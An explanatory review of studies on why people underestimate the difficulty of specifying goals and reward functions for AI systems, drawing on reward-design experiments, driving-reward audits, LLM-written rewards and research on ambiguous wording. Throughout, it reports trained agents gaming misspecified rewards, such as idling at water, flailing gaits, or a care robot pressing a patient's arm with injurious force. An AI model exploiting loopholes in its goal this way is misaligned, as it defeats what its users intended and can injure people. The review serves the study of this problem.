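One could use these studies to explain why people might underestimate how hard it is to specify a goal. A person judges the difficulty by the constraints she can think of, and she thinks of a constraint only if something in her mental picture of the task reminds her of it. If that picture lacks detail, she thinks of few constraints and the task looks easy. She gets no warning that she has missed any, because a constraint she has forgotten feels the same as one that doesn't exist.

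Suppose a family asks its robot to clear the table after dinner. The invented example below shows how a novice and a specialist (someone who knows both households and robots) might each spell out the request.

| Condition | Novice | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plates, glasses and cutlery go to the kitchen | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing gets broken | Yes | Yes |
| Leftovers go in the fridge | Yes | Yes |
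| Homework, medicine and flowers stay where they are | No | Yes |
| Nobody loses a plate they are still eating from | No | Yes |
| Dirty dishes don't end up in the bin or under the table | No | Yes |
| Knives stay away from the toddler | No | Yes |
| The robot asks before throwing food away | No | Yes |
| The nut-free portion stays separate from the rest | No | No |

The novice sees a task with three conditions, and since she has stated all three, she expects it to go well every evening. The specialist has pictured the robot moving through the room and asked some general questions, such as what else the robot might disturb and how it could empty the table without really clearing it. These questions help her in the same way the laws of physics helped the doctoral students, because they also apply to a vacuum cleaner or a delivery van. But nothing reminded her of the allergy, so she didn't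 think of that condition.

How much the omissions matter depends on the robot. Say that it always meets a stated condition and meets each unstated one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The novice left out six conditions, so her evenings go well with probability *p*⁶. If *p* is 0.95, that is 74%, and the specialist, who left out one, gets 95%. With a robot that guesses right 99% of the time, the novice gets 94%. With one that guesses right 80% of the time, she gets 26%. A thin picture is thus a serious mistake with a poor robot and a small one with a good robot. (The assumption about stated conditions flatters the specialist, since Yang and colleagues found that language models followed long lists of requirements less accurately.)

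The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people judge difficulty by counting the constraints they see, which no study described here tested directly. The undergraduates who rated physics problems relied partly on other signs, including how unfamiliar the problem was, and such signs can make a task look harder than it is. The argument therefore works best for familiar chores like clearing a table. Someone writing a reward function for the first time may expect it to be hard before thinking of any constraints.

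### Expecting the computer to understand

A person might also leave conditions out because she assumes the machine already knows them. *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming* (Pea, 1986) reports persistent misconceptions in beginners from primary school to college age, whatever programming language they used. Pea traced these to one "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind in the language can interpret what the programmer means.

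*Why Is programming an unnatural activity?* (Thomas, 2012), a post to a mailing list about teaching children to program, summarises the three kinds of error that Pea identified. Beginners may think that the computer attends to several lines at once, that the program can see what will happen elsewhere in itself, or that their code contains more of their meaning than they put there. In one example, a program checks whether Size equals 10 and, if so, prints "Hello", then counts upwards, printing each value of Size. The computer carries out the lines in order, so it finishes the check before the counting starts. But eight of 15 high-school students in their second year of programming predicted that "Hello" would appear after the 10. They seem to have read the first line as a standing instruction, as a human assistant might.

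As written, Thomas's program would probably never print a 10 either, because in Python, the language it resembles, that counting instruction stops at 9. Thomas remarks that experienced programmers also read meaning into their code that isn't there, and his own program may be an unintended example.

Someone with these students' superbug may have thought of the homework on the table and decided that it goes without saying, while someone with a thin representation hasn't thought of it. Both write the same short instruction, so a researcher can't tell the two mistakes apart without asking the writer what else the robot should take care of.

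The superbug, the belief that a computer can work out what its user means, was false in 1986. It is partly true of language models, which often fill in conditions that a request leaves out, but a beginner who assumes that a model understands everything has no reason to check. Pea's students could run the program and see that "Hello" never appeared, whereas a chatbot usually produces something plausible whether or not it has filled in the missing conditions correctly.

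### Where experts go wrong

Several results suggest that a fuller picture of a problem doesn't always lead to a better estimate of its difficulty, so experts may not be the right people to ask how hard a goal is to specify. One of the Pittsburgh laboratory's physics professors took much longer than a student over a problem because he put too much into his picture of it and worked out a quantity he didn't need. Once he realised that the problem was simpler than he had thought, he solved it in about a minute and twenty seconds.

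Experts can also overrate what they know. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil reported in 2016 that people with more education judged fairly accurately how well they could explain generally familiar topics, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college subject. Fisher and Keil think the graduates remembered once understanding the material but didn't realise how much of the detail they had forgotten. Their study is more direct evidence than the historical cases Shiffrin and colleagues offer for illusions among scientists, although a degree is a modest form of expertise and most graduates don't use theirs every day.

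In a 1999 study of a different error, Pamela Hinds asked people with varying experience of mobile phones to predict how long beginners would take to complete a task with one. The most experienced users made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct the bias didn't help them much. People with intermediate experience may have been the best judges. Hinds found the same pattern in a second study, where she controlled how much practice participants got, so the pattern doesn't just reflect what sort of person becomes an expert.

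The two errors have different consequences for AI goals. An engineer who studied reward functions years ago might wrongly think she can still write a good one, as Fisher and Keil's graduates misjudged themselves. An engineer who is right about her own ability could still misjudge other people, as Hinds's experts did, and build a product that requires customers to state their goals in a way that only engineers find easy.

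Expertise may even lead people to list fewer conditions. A parent who has cleared the table every night for ten years moves the knives out of reach without thinking, and may be less likely to write that step down than a babysitter who learned the rule last week. The experts in the physics study mentioned both the principles and the ordinary details of inclined planes, which doesn't support this worry. But they had been asked to say everything they knew, and people giving instructions rarely are.

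Simon noticed that people fit new information to the ideas they already have, which helps them understand it but tends to preserve their existing view of the problem. An engineer who has spent years making robots avoid collisions may see the dinner table mainly as a set of obstacles.

### The expertise that AI goals require

"Expert" could mean several things here, but the conditions come from knowledge of the domain. Parents know about the homework and the toddler, and an agronomist knows what a farm needs, whatever they think about neural networks. General scientific training did little to help the chemists in Voss's study with Soviet agriculture, so AI developers probably can't rely on skill in machine learning to know what matters in a hospital or a school.

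Someone who understands the learning algorithm can predict what the machine will do with an incomplete statement of a goal. A parent might never think of putting the dishes in the bin, because no guest would do that. Someone who knows that training favours whatever earns the most reward can see that an empty table is easier to achieve than a clean kitchen. But even reinforcement-learning experts have written flawed reward functions by ranking states from good to bad, which overlooks how rewards add up over time.

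Knowledge of past failures is probably the most useful of the three for judging difficulty, although this is an inference, since no study described here compared them. A programmer who had read about the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards could recognize a similar case. She could also lower her forecast of success without knowing what would go wrong. If seven of her last ten instructions needed repair, she has reason to doubt the eleventh even when it looks complete. The architect who doubles his client's budget reasons the same way. Because he has built houses before, he expects extra costs that he can't yet list.

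Few people have all three kinds of knowledge, so organisations often divide the problem among specialists. Simon quotes an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship in the 1920s, with some fourteen departments adding their requirements in turn. Each department knew its own part well. The hardest stage came when they put the parts together and found that the requirements conflicted, which no department could have seen from its own list.

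## Studies of people writing reward functions

A computer can check a reward function for a small simulated world in minutes. It works out which behaviour would earn the most reward, and researchers compare that with the behaviour the writer wanted. Studies of people writing reward functions can therefore measure performance much more directly than the experiments with zippers, where student judges had to score written explanations.

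The main controlled study of trained people is *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), in which Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour each to train a simulated agent. They call the participants experts, a generous term for a group of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course covering reinforcement learning (training by reward) in depth could take part. The results therefore describe people who know how reward functions work but don't necessarily write them for a living.

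### Thirty people and a grid

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. On each of 200 steps it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating makes it "not hungry" for one step, but it can eat only if it is at the food and isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water to drink. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

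Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The instructions told them that the agent should eat as much as possible, so they didn't have to guess what the researchers wanted. A correct answer was also easy to write. The numbers 0, 0, 1, 1 reproduce the task metric exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from them.

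Each participant also picked a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, then submitted the best combination. They earned $40, and another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 people worked with a 6×6 grid, but they struggled so much that the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

Booth and colleagues judged each submitted reward function by computing the best behaviour under it, so a weak learning algorithm couldn't affect the result. They called the function valid for a layout if this behaviour kept the agent fed as often as the best behaviour under the task metric did.

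| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4×4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Participants had to write one reward function that works wherever the food and water are, and 53% failed. Many of them had a rule that worked in the easy layouts but was wrong in the hardest. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) try to avoid this problem in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment.

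Participants could easily have missed the hard layouts, in which the food and water are in opposite corners. The computer placed the food and water at random each time someone trained a new agent, and four of the 12 possible placements are hard layouts. If all placements were equally likely, a participant who trained only three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing one. That person might have watched three successful runs and submitted a misspecified reward function without realizing it.

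### Why the agent never eats

One participant chose rewards by ranking the agent's four possible states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty got 1.0, being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1.0. Ranking thirst as worse than hunger is reasonable, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But Booth and colleagues found that the best behaviour under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

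A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4×4 grid, and compare staying at the water with making one trip to the food and back. The calculation uses these simplifications:

- An agent that drinks on every step never gets thirsty. (Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same grid, where each drink prevents thirst for one step before the 10% risk returns.)
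- The agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food.
- It eats for ten steps, the average time before a 10% risk per step makes it thirsty, and earns the full 1.0 on each of them.
- It then walks straight back and drinks once.
- Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the beginning and end of the 200 steps make no difference.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
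| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| Staying at the water instead | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

Staying at the water earns more than twice as much. Compared with staying, each step of eating gains 0.7 points and each thirsty step loses 1.3, so ten steps of eating gain 7 points and the walk back loses 11.7. The assumptions about thirst also favour the trip, because the agent would actually reach the food without getting thirsty only 39% of the time and would otherwise have to turn back without eating. Leaving the food early doesn't help, because every step away from the water carries the same risk of a long walk at −1 per step.

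The trip beats staying only if the food is at most five steps away, since 7 must be greater than 1.3*d*, where *d* is the number of steps to the food. At three steps, the shortest distance in this grid, the trip earns 0.48 per step. Allowing for thirst on the way out and on the last step of eating lowers this to about 0.32, which is too close to 0.3 for such a rough calculation to show whether the trip is better.

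Even if the participant had noticed the agent standing at the water and made the obvious repair, cutting the 0.3 to zero, the agent would still have stayed there for no reward. The −1 for being hungry and thirsty makes any journey too risky. At nine steps, a lucky trip would earn 10 points for eating and lose 9 on the way back, a net gain of one point. Trips on which the agent gets thirsty early would lose far more than that on average.

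Participant 23 recognised this kind of danger, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function this person submitted, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, gave 0.5 for that state. It was valid in the easy layouts but failed with food and water in opposite corners. By the same rough calculation, a lucky trip of nine steps each way earns almost exactly the same as staying at the water, so if the agent gets thirsty at all on the way out, staying would have earned more. The participant evidently understood the principle but didn't know how large the numbers could safely be.

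### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and then sorted their remarks into themes. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the states by how good each was in itself. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time, and some did both. Both figures count only what people said, so the second leaves out anyone who thought about totals without mentioning it. Still, Booth and colleagues consider the neglect of totals the main cause of the invalid reward functions, and the worked example fits that explanation well.

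These participants judged each state by how it looked on its own, much as novices in the sorting studies grouped physics problems by the objects in them. Unlike the novice in the dinner table example, who left out the homework and the toddler, they had a complete and correct statement of the goal in their instructions. Almost all (97%) added to it, mostly by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty or punishing it for being thirsty. So forgetting a condition can't explain these failures. Participants knew what they wanted but misjudged the effect their numbers would have. That makes writing a reward function look more like explaining how a zipper works than giving a recipe.

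There was a sensible reason for the additions. An agent rewarded only for success may wander for a long time before learning anything, so practitioners often add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called reward shaping. It wasn't necessary here, but participants had only an hour and may not have known that. The bonus also depended on how well the agent did overall, so a reward function that helped the agent learn quickly in most layouts could have earned the extra $10 even if it failed the researchers' test in the hardest one.

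The same point weakens another of the study's findings, that participants tended to overfit, or tune their reward functions to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues checked whether any of each person's earlier attempts did much better than their final choice with any of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had made such an attempt. One participant abandoned a reward function that would have kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run with one of these algorithms, and submitted one that kept it fed for about one step in every five runs.

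But participants had chosen their own algorithm and settings, which the researchers did not use in the test. The bonus encouraged participants to tune their reward function to the algorithm they would submit with it. The measure is also lenient, since a single better result with any of the three algorithms was enough. Under a stricter version that averages over the three, the share is 11 of 24. And an overfit reward function isn't necessarily misspecified, because it can specify the goal correctly and still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn from.

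Overfitting a reward function to one learning algorithm limits what people can learn from testing it. Most participants worked by trial and error, trying 4.1 reward functions on average. In a separate set of computer experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did, changed one setting of the learning algorithm, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function from the study with people kept the agent fed for about 46 steps per run with one algorithm, but the agent almost never ate with another. A designer who tried it once would have judged it excellent or useless, depending on the algorithm. With such feedback, people could write reward functions for years without finding out how good they are at it.

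### People without training

Rani and colleagues tested whether untrained people do much worse than trained people, who fail about half the time on a small grid. They recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken a course on AI. In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. For each video, they had to write a statement that would make a machine behave the same way.

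Participants did this once in each of two formats. In the goal format, they picked the facts that should be true at the end, such as where the suitcase is. In the reward format, they filled in a table of scores for taking an action while some fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, all shown on the screen.

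Two smaller studies followed. In one, five people watched new videos that showed when a fact stopped being true. In the other, 15 people did only the suitcase task and scored facts alone, without actions.

| Study | Answers in each format | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main study | 45 | 82% | 53% |
| Videos showing when facts become false | 15 | 27% | 33% |
| Scores for facts alone | 15 | 33% | 33% |

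Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right, but in the main study people did much worse with them, mostly because they included facts that were true only along the way. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end of the video. Including that fact makes the goal impossible to achieve. These people described the whole procedure instead of the result. Once the videos showed which facts had become false, people did about equally well with the two formats. The 82% figure therefore probably reflects misunderstood instructions more than any deep difficulty with goals.

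The researchers conclude that untrained people are "not as bad at specifying reward functions as is generally assumed". The samples are too small to support a much stronger conclusion, and the error rates are high for such easy conditions. A video showed participants the goal, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. The robots also behaved predictably, whereas thirst in the grid was random. Untrained people got 47% of their reward functions right in the main study, and 47% of the trained people succeeded in the hardest layouts, but this is a coincidence, and the two tasks have too little in common to compare.

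Rani and colleagues also expected people to say too little more often than too much, and the opposite happened. In the main study, 36% of the reward functions were correct but longer than necessary, while 9% were correct but allowed some other behaviour as well. In the other two studies, every correct answer was longer than necessary. Among the wrong goals, about three quarters contained an incorrect fact, and hardly any merely left one out. (The paper's own summary of results labels the wrong answers as incomplete lists, which contradicts its text.)

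This result suggests that people who have a complete list of relevant facts tend to use more of it than they need. The trained participants did something similar when they added rewards for quenching thirst to a goal that was only about food. The result seems to be only weak evidence against the view that people mainly go wrong by leaving things out, because participants had every relevant fact on the screen and so were unlikely to omit any. A family at the dinner table would have to draw up the list themselves, which is most of the work.

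People were much better at reading statements than at writing them. Another 15 participants saw a correct goal or a correct set of rewards and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. The test didn't measure whether people could catch their own mistakes by rereading what they wrote, because every statement was correct and one of the three videos always matched it. Someone checking her own reward function has to imagine the possible behaviours herself, without videos to show her any she has missed, such as a vacuum cleaner driving backwards.

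### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Researchers who write reward functions for publication have more time than an hour and more at stake than ten dollars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals. The review is now history as far as driving is concerned, but it covers finished professional work, which neither of the laboratory studies does. (The three studies aren't fully independent. Knox also worked on the grid study, and Booth worked on both laboratory studies.)

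For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured staying parked. If a successful trip scores *S*, a crash scores *C* and staying parked scores *P*, the break-even probability of success *p* satisfies *P* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, a crash scores −900 and staying parked scores 0. Then *p* is 0.9, so the reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. That is about one crash every 95 kilometres, even though the penalty looks severe. To require at least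 a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

Few people would arrive at a number like that by asking themselves how bad a crash feels compared with a successful trip, and none of the published reward functions came close to it. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

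Designers can defend mild penalties for crashes, because an agent that still drives badly may learn from a harsh penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer could start with a mild penalty and raise it as the driving improves. It is also unclear how many of these researchers had misjudged their own reward functions. They were training cars in simulators, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, so some may not have cared how many crashes their reward function would allow on a real road.

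Of the 19 reward functions, 13 clearly included shaping, such as penalties for changing lanes or for leaving the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. As in the grid, the mistake is to reward something that usually goes with good driving even when good driving requires the opposite.

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions had used trial and error, adjusting the function until the car drove acceptably. In a small survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function the same way, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in it. Trial and error probably catches the worst loopholes, which would explain why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular failures in the driving papers.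 But it tests only the behaviour that an agent happens to learn. A reward function can score a crash above staying parked without giving its author any reason to doubt it, as long as the trained car mostly avoids crashing.

### When language models write the rewards

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods in which a model writes a reward function as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, and most searches trained 40 versions of the robot. The researchers say that rewards written this way typically do far better than human-written ones.

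Higher scores didn't always mean that the robots did what people wanted. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained robots on how fully each robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour was, without knowing which method had produced each clip. In nine of the 67 clips of a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk or crawl, the robot earned more than 75% of the available reward on the benchmark's own scale. It flailed its way forward in all nine, and the raters judged them all unnatural. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

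The benchmark's own reward function was at fault as well as the language models. To test it, the researchers programmed one humanoid to hop along facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained robots. The people who wrote that reward function presumably believed that it described walking. The task descriptions didn't say how the robots should move, either. By the definitions used here, the benchmark's goal was at best underspecified, so a model can score highly without finding the gait its author imagined.

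The ratings came from only two people, both of whom worked on the project, so they are weak support for general claims about naturalness. The raters agreed fairly well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about how natural it looked (0.54). On the humanoid tasks, though, 70 of 73 ratings gave the lowest possible score for naturalness, so the raters can't have disagreed much there. Unnatural behaviour was not typical of the other tasks. Across all the tasks rated for naturalness, only 11 of the 75 clips with high marks for completion got low marks for naturalness.

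The revisions improved the robots' behaviour without bringing the written rules any closer to the benchmark's. Across 40 combinations of method and object-handling task for a robot arm, the distance between the written rules and the benchmark's shrank significantly in one combination and grew in ten over five rounds of revision. The benchmark's rules may not be what anyone wants either, so failing to approach them isn't necessarily bad. But someone who has a language model write the rules can watch the score rise and learn little about whether the model has stated her goal correctly.

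### What people thought of their own attempts

None of these studies recorded how well people expected to do before they tried. Of 30 trained participants, 16 wrote a reward function that failed in some layouts. All 16 might have known they would do badly, like Ana, or never noticed, like Carla. Booth and colleagues could easily have asked each participant, at the start and again at the end, in how many of the 12 layouts their reward function would work, then compared the answers with the results already on the computer.

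The sessions do contain some hints. About half the participants pointed out a mistake in their own reward function before changing it, so they could recognize their errors once they had seen an agent misbehave. Those who had already written a correct reward function typically kept editing it, perhaps because they doubted it or wanted the bonus. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether the agent had met their expectations, but the paper doesn't tally the answers, and by then participants had been watching their agents for almost an hour.

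Rani and colleagues come closest to measuring confidence, by asking participants to rate their own performance from 0 to 20 after each task. The paper doesn't state which end of the scale means success, but people gave the highest ratings for the easy task of matching statements to videos, so a high rating presumably means they thought they had done well. In the main study, participants rated themselves 14.2 for goals, of which they got 18% right, and 10.2 for reward functions, of which they got 47% right.

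So people thought they had done better with goals than with rewards, although they had done much worse. They also found goals less demanding, and finished in 82 seconds on average compared with 149 for rewards. They may have assumed that because ticking facts on a list was easy, they had ticked the right ones. They had more doubts about rewards, and one person in an early trial of the survey said, "I'm very bad at this". Ratings like these can't show whether people were too confident or not confident enough about rewards, but comparing the formats is more informative because the same 15 people rated both. In the third study, participants got exactly as many goals right as reward functions, but still rated themselves at 16.5 for goals and 12.8 for rewards.

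## Studies of people stating goals in ordinary language

Most people who give an AI system a goal write a sentence and never see a table of rewards or a list of facts to tick. A sentence is easy to write and tends to feel complete to its author, who knows what she means and so doesn't notice what the words leave open.

Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, review several experiments on illusions of understanding. In one, speakers recorded an ambiguous phrase with one of four meanings in mind and predicted whether a listener would pick the right one. Both speakers and listeners were too optimistic, even when they shared no language. In another, people overestimated how well readers of their e-mails could tell when they were being sarcastic. The overestimate disappeared when they read their own messages aloud in a tone that contradicted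 what they meant. Apparently the writers had been hearing the intended tone in their heads and assuming it was in the text. Someone who types "clear the table" may likewise picture the dishes going into the sink without noticing that the instruction doesn't mention it.

Petrasch and Jucks tested whether people make the same mistake about chatbots. They played scenes between a student and a chatbot to 327 students in German-speaking countries. In one scene, Hannah asks how much longer the cafeteria will be open. The chatbot tells her half an hour, but she finds the doors locked. She tells it, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." In another version, she gets there in time and says the same words. A computer voice reads the remark in a neutral tone in both versions.

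Across six such scenes, the students heard sarcasm in an average of 82% of the remarks that followed a bad outcome and 2% of those that followed a good one. They thought the chatbot would detect it in 36% and 1%, respectively. The chatbot could not see the locked doors, so some students evidently assumed it knew something that only they and Hannah knew.

Petrasch and Jucks conclude that people tend to expect chatbots to detect the meaning they see themselves. But even after a bad outcome, most of the answers were "no" or "maybe", and when the students had to choose the chatbot's next reply, only 18% of their choices fitted the sarcasm. Nobody checked what ChatGPT would have replied, so some of the 36% of answers that were "yes" may have been right. However, these students were bystanders, and someone who wrote the sentence herself might expect more of the chatbot. In one of the earlier experiments,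 speakers overestimated how well listeners would understand them, while people who knew the intended meaning but only overheard the sentence did not.

### Words that people think they share

Even writers who try to imagine their readers usually assume that they and their readers agree on what the words mean. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, using the names of common animals and American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people one name and 36 pairs of other names from the same list, and asked which of each pair was more similar to it, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants saw every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't just guessing. They also estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

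The researchers then sorted the people who had received the same name into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method prefers few groups and adds another only when people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency can explain. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. A sample of about 90 people per name had probably missed some of the rarer groups, so Marti and colleagues estimated the total with a formula that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, the estimate is

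*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of groups found, *n* the number of people, *f*₁ the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If many people are in a group of their own, there are probably many more groups that the sample missed. Suppose 100 people fall into 12 groups, six of them with one member and three with two. The formula adds 0.99 × 36/6, or about six, for a total of 18. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. By their estimate, two people picked at random would share a variant 14% to 70% of the time for an animal, depending on which one, and 13% to 33% of the time for a politician.

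"Variants of meaning" overstates the difference. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin will still point to the same birds, and a robot that fetches the toy penguin will satisfy both of them. They differ in the qualities they connect with the word. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied to each name. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. Goals for AI systems often depend on words like "tidy", "safe" and "polite", which people seem likely to disagree about, as they did about "graceful".

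People's estimates of agreement are more relevant to goals than the number of variants is. Participants thought that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most participants thought they were in the majority. The estimates rose noticeably only when more than about 80% of people actually agreed.

Some of this would happen without any bias. A person who can't tell which of her answers are unusual does best to make roughly the same estimate every time, and she will then overestimate agreement when she is in the minority. The flat estimates therefore don't prove that people are self-centred, but they do suggest that a writer can't easily tell which of her words a reader will take differently, and so which ones she needs to define.

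People who state a goal may also know less about the words they use than they think. In *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (2014), Jonathan Kominsky and Frank Keil asked people to estimate how many differences they could name between the things that two similar words refer to, and then to list them. Both children and adults overestimated, young children more so. Adults judged themselves accurately on a different language task, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result. Kominsky and Keil connect it with people's reliance on others to settle exactly what a word covers, which resembles the finding that people feel they understand what they can look up. For example, someone who tells an agent to archive her old files rather than delete them may be sure that the two words differ but unable to say what should happen to the files.

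### Contracts that seemed clear

Contracts also run into this problem, even though lawyers write them more carefully than most people write messages to a chatbot. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, describe an 1864 English case about cotton due to travel from Bombay to Liverpool on the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name made the voyage, one in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell between their arrivals, and the buyer refused the cotton from the later ship. The court accepted his argument that there had never been a contract, because he and the seller had different ships in mind.

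Solan and colleagues gave laypeople and judges insurance cases of a kind that had divided real courts. The questions included whether "pollution" covers an injury from sandblasting equipment and whether "earth movement" covers damage to a building from a percussive force. Participants split roughly evenly, and people on both sides tended to think they were in the majority. Both judges and laypeople overestimated how many others agreed with them.

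American courts generally don't let outside evidence contradict a contract whose wording is clear, so a judge who mistakes her own reading for the only reasonable one may exclude the evidence she would need to notice her mistake. Similarly, someone who thinks her instruction to a machine is clear sees no reason to test it.

The original study had only four test cases about two terms. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues repeated it with 1,380 people and 25 terms in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (2023). In one case, Tom's home insurance covers wind damage, defined as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". A strong wind drives waves from a lake into his house, and the waves damage the roof. The question is whether the policy covers this damage. In cases like this, which the researchers expected to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement with their own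 answer by 15 percentage points on average. Their estimates rose by only about two percentage points for every ten-point increase in actual agreement.

Tom's policy contains a definition, which the policies in the earlier study lacked. The definition specifies how fast the wind must blow but leaves open whether damage from waves counts as damage "from" wind. So adding a definition to a goal may just lead people to disagree about another word instead.

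The 15-point overestimate comes from cases that the researchers picked because they thought people would disagree about them, so it doesn't show that people always expect too much agreement. Like the quiz-taker in Moore and Healy's model, a person who is used to being understood may reason properly and still overestimate agreement about an unusually unclear clause. In some cases where nearly everyone agreed, participants slightly underestimated the agreement.

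People seem not to notice when they move from a clear case to an unclear one. Solan and colleagues point out that everyone agrees a table is furniture, but people disagree about lamps. Someone who writes "move the furniture into the hall" is probably picturing tables and chairs, but a robot following that instruction will also have to decide whether a lamp counts as furniture.

Even people who study this error can make it. Waldon and colleagues had written a version of each case that they thought the policy clearly didn't cover, but only 72% of answers to these versions were "no". For a few cases, people's answers were nearly the same whether the researchers had meant the claim to be clearly covered, clearly not covered or controversial. The researchers admit to some false consensus bias. In 2023, they also asked a language model to predict which cases would divide people. It did poorly without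 examples and better with them, though still not reliably. A current model might be more useful for finding the unclear words in a goal.

### Children who find loopholes

People can still be aware that what someone says may differ from what they want. A girl whose father tells her, "It's time to put the tablet down," might exploit a loophole by putting it down on the table and continuing to play. In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues asked 260 parents about this kind of behaviour in their 425 children, aged 3 to 18. The parents reported that 60% of the children exploited loopholes or used to. Among the children who had stopped, the habit had begun at 5.6 years on average, peaked at 7.4 and faded at 9.3.

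The researchers also tested what people think of such behaviour, using stories based on the parents' examples. In one story, a mother says, "I don't want to see anything on the floor," and her daughter Avni puts everything on top of her bed. The 55 adults expected a child who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who simply disobeyed, and they expected the parent to find it funnier. The 20 children also expected loopholes to lead to less trouble, and they smiled or laughed at 40% of the loopholes and 5% of the other endings. The researchers call the children's part a pilot because the sample was small.

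To use a loophole on purpose, a child has to know what her parent wants, what the words allow, and that the two differ. Bridgers and colleagues propose that she first works out what the speaker probably means and how much she would lose by complying. If she would lose a lot, she looks for other readings of the words, gives more weight to the ones that suit her, and acts on one of those. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, a later version of the work, attributes the behaviour to a conflict of goals combined with a pressure to cooperate. The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards did so without any of this reasoning and without knowing what its owner wanted.

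From about the age of six, many people can find an unwanted reading of someone else's request, but this doesn't show that they look for one in their own. The father presumably didn't see the loophole coming, but he had little reason to look for it. His daughter knows what he meant, and he can tell her so in a few seconds, whereas trying to close every loophole in advance would take far too long.

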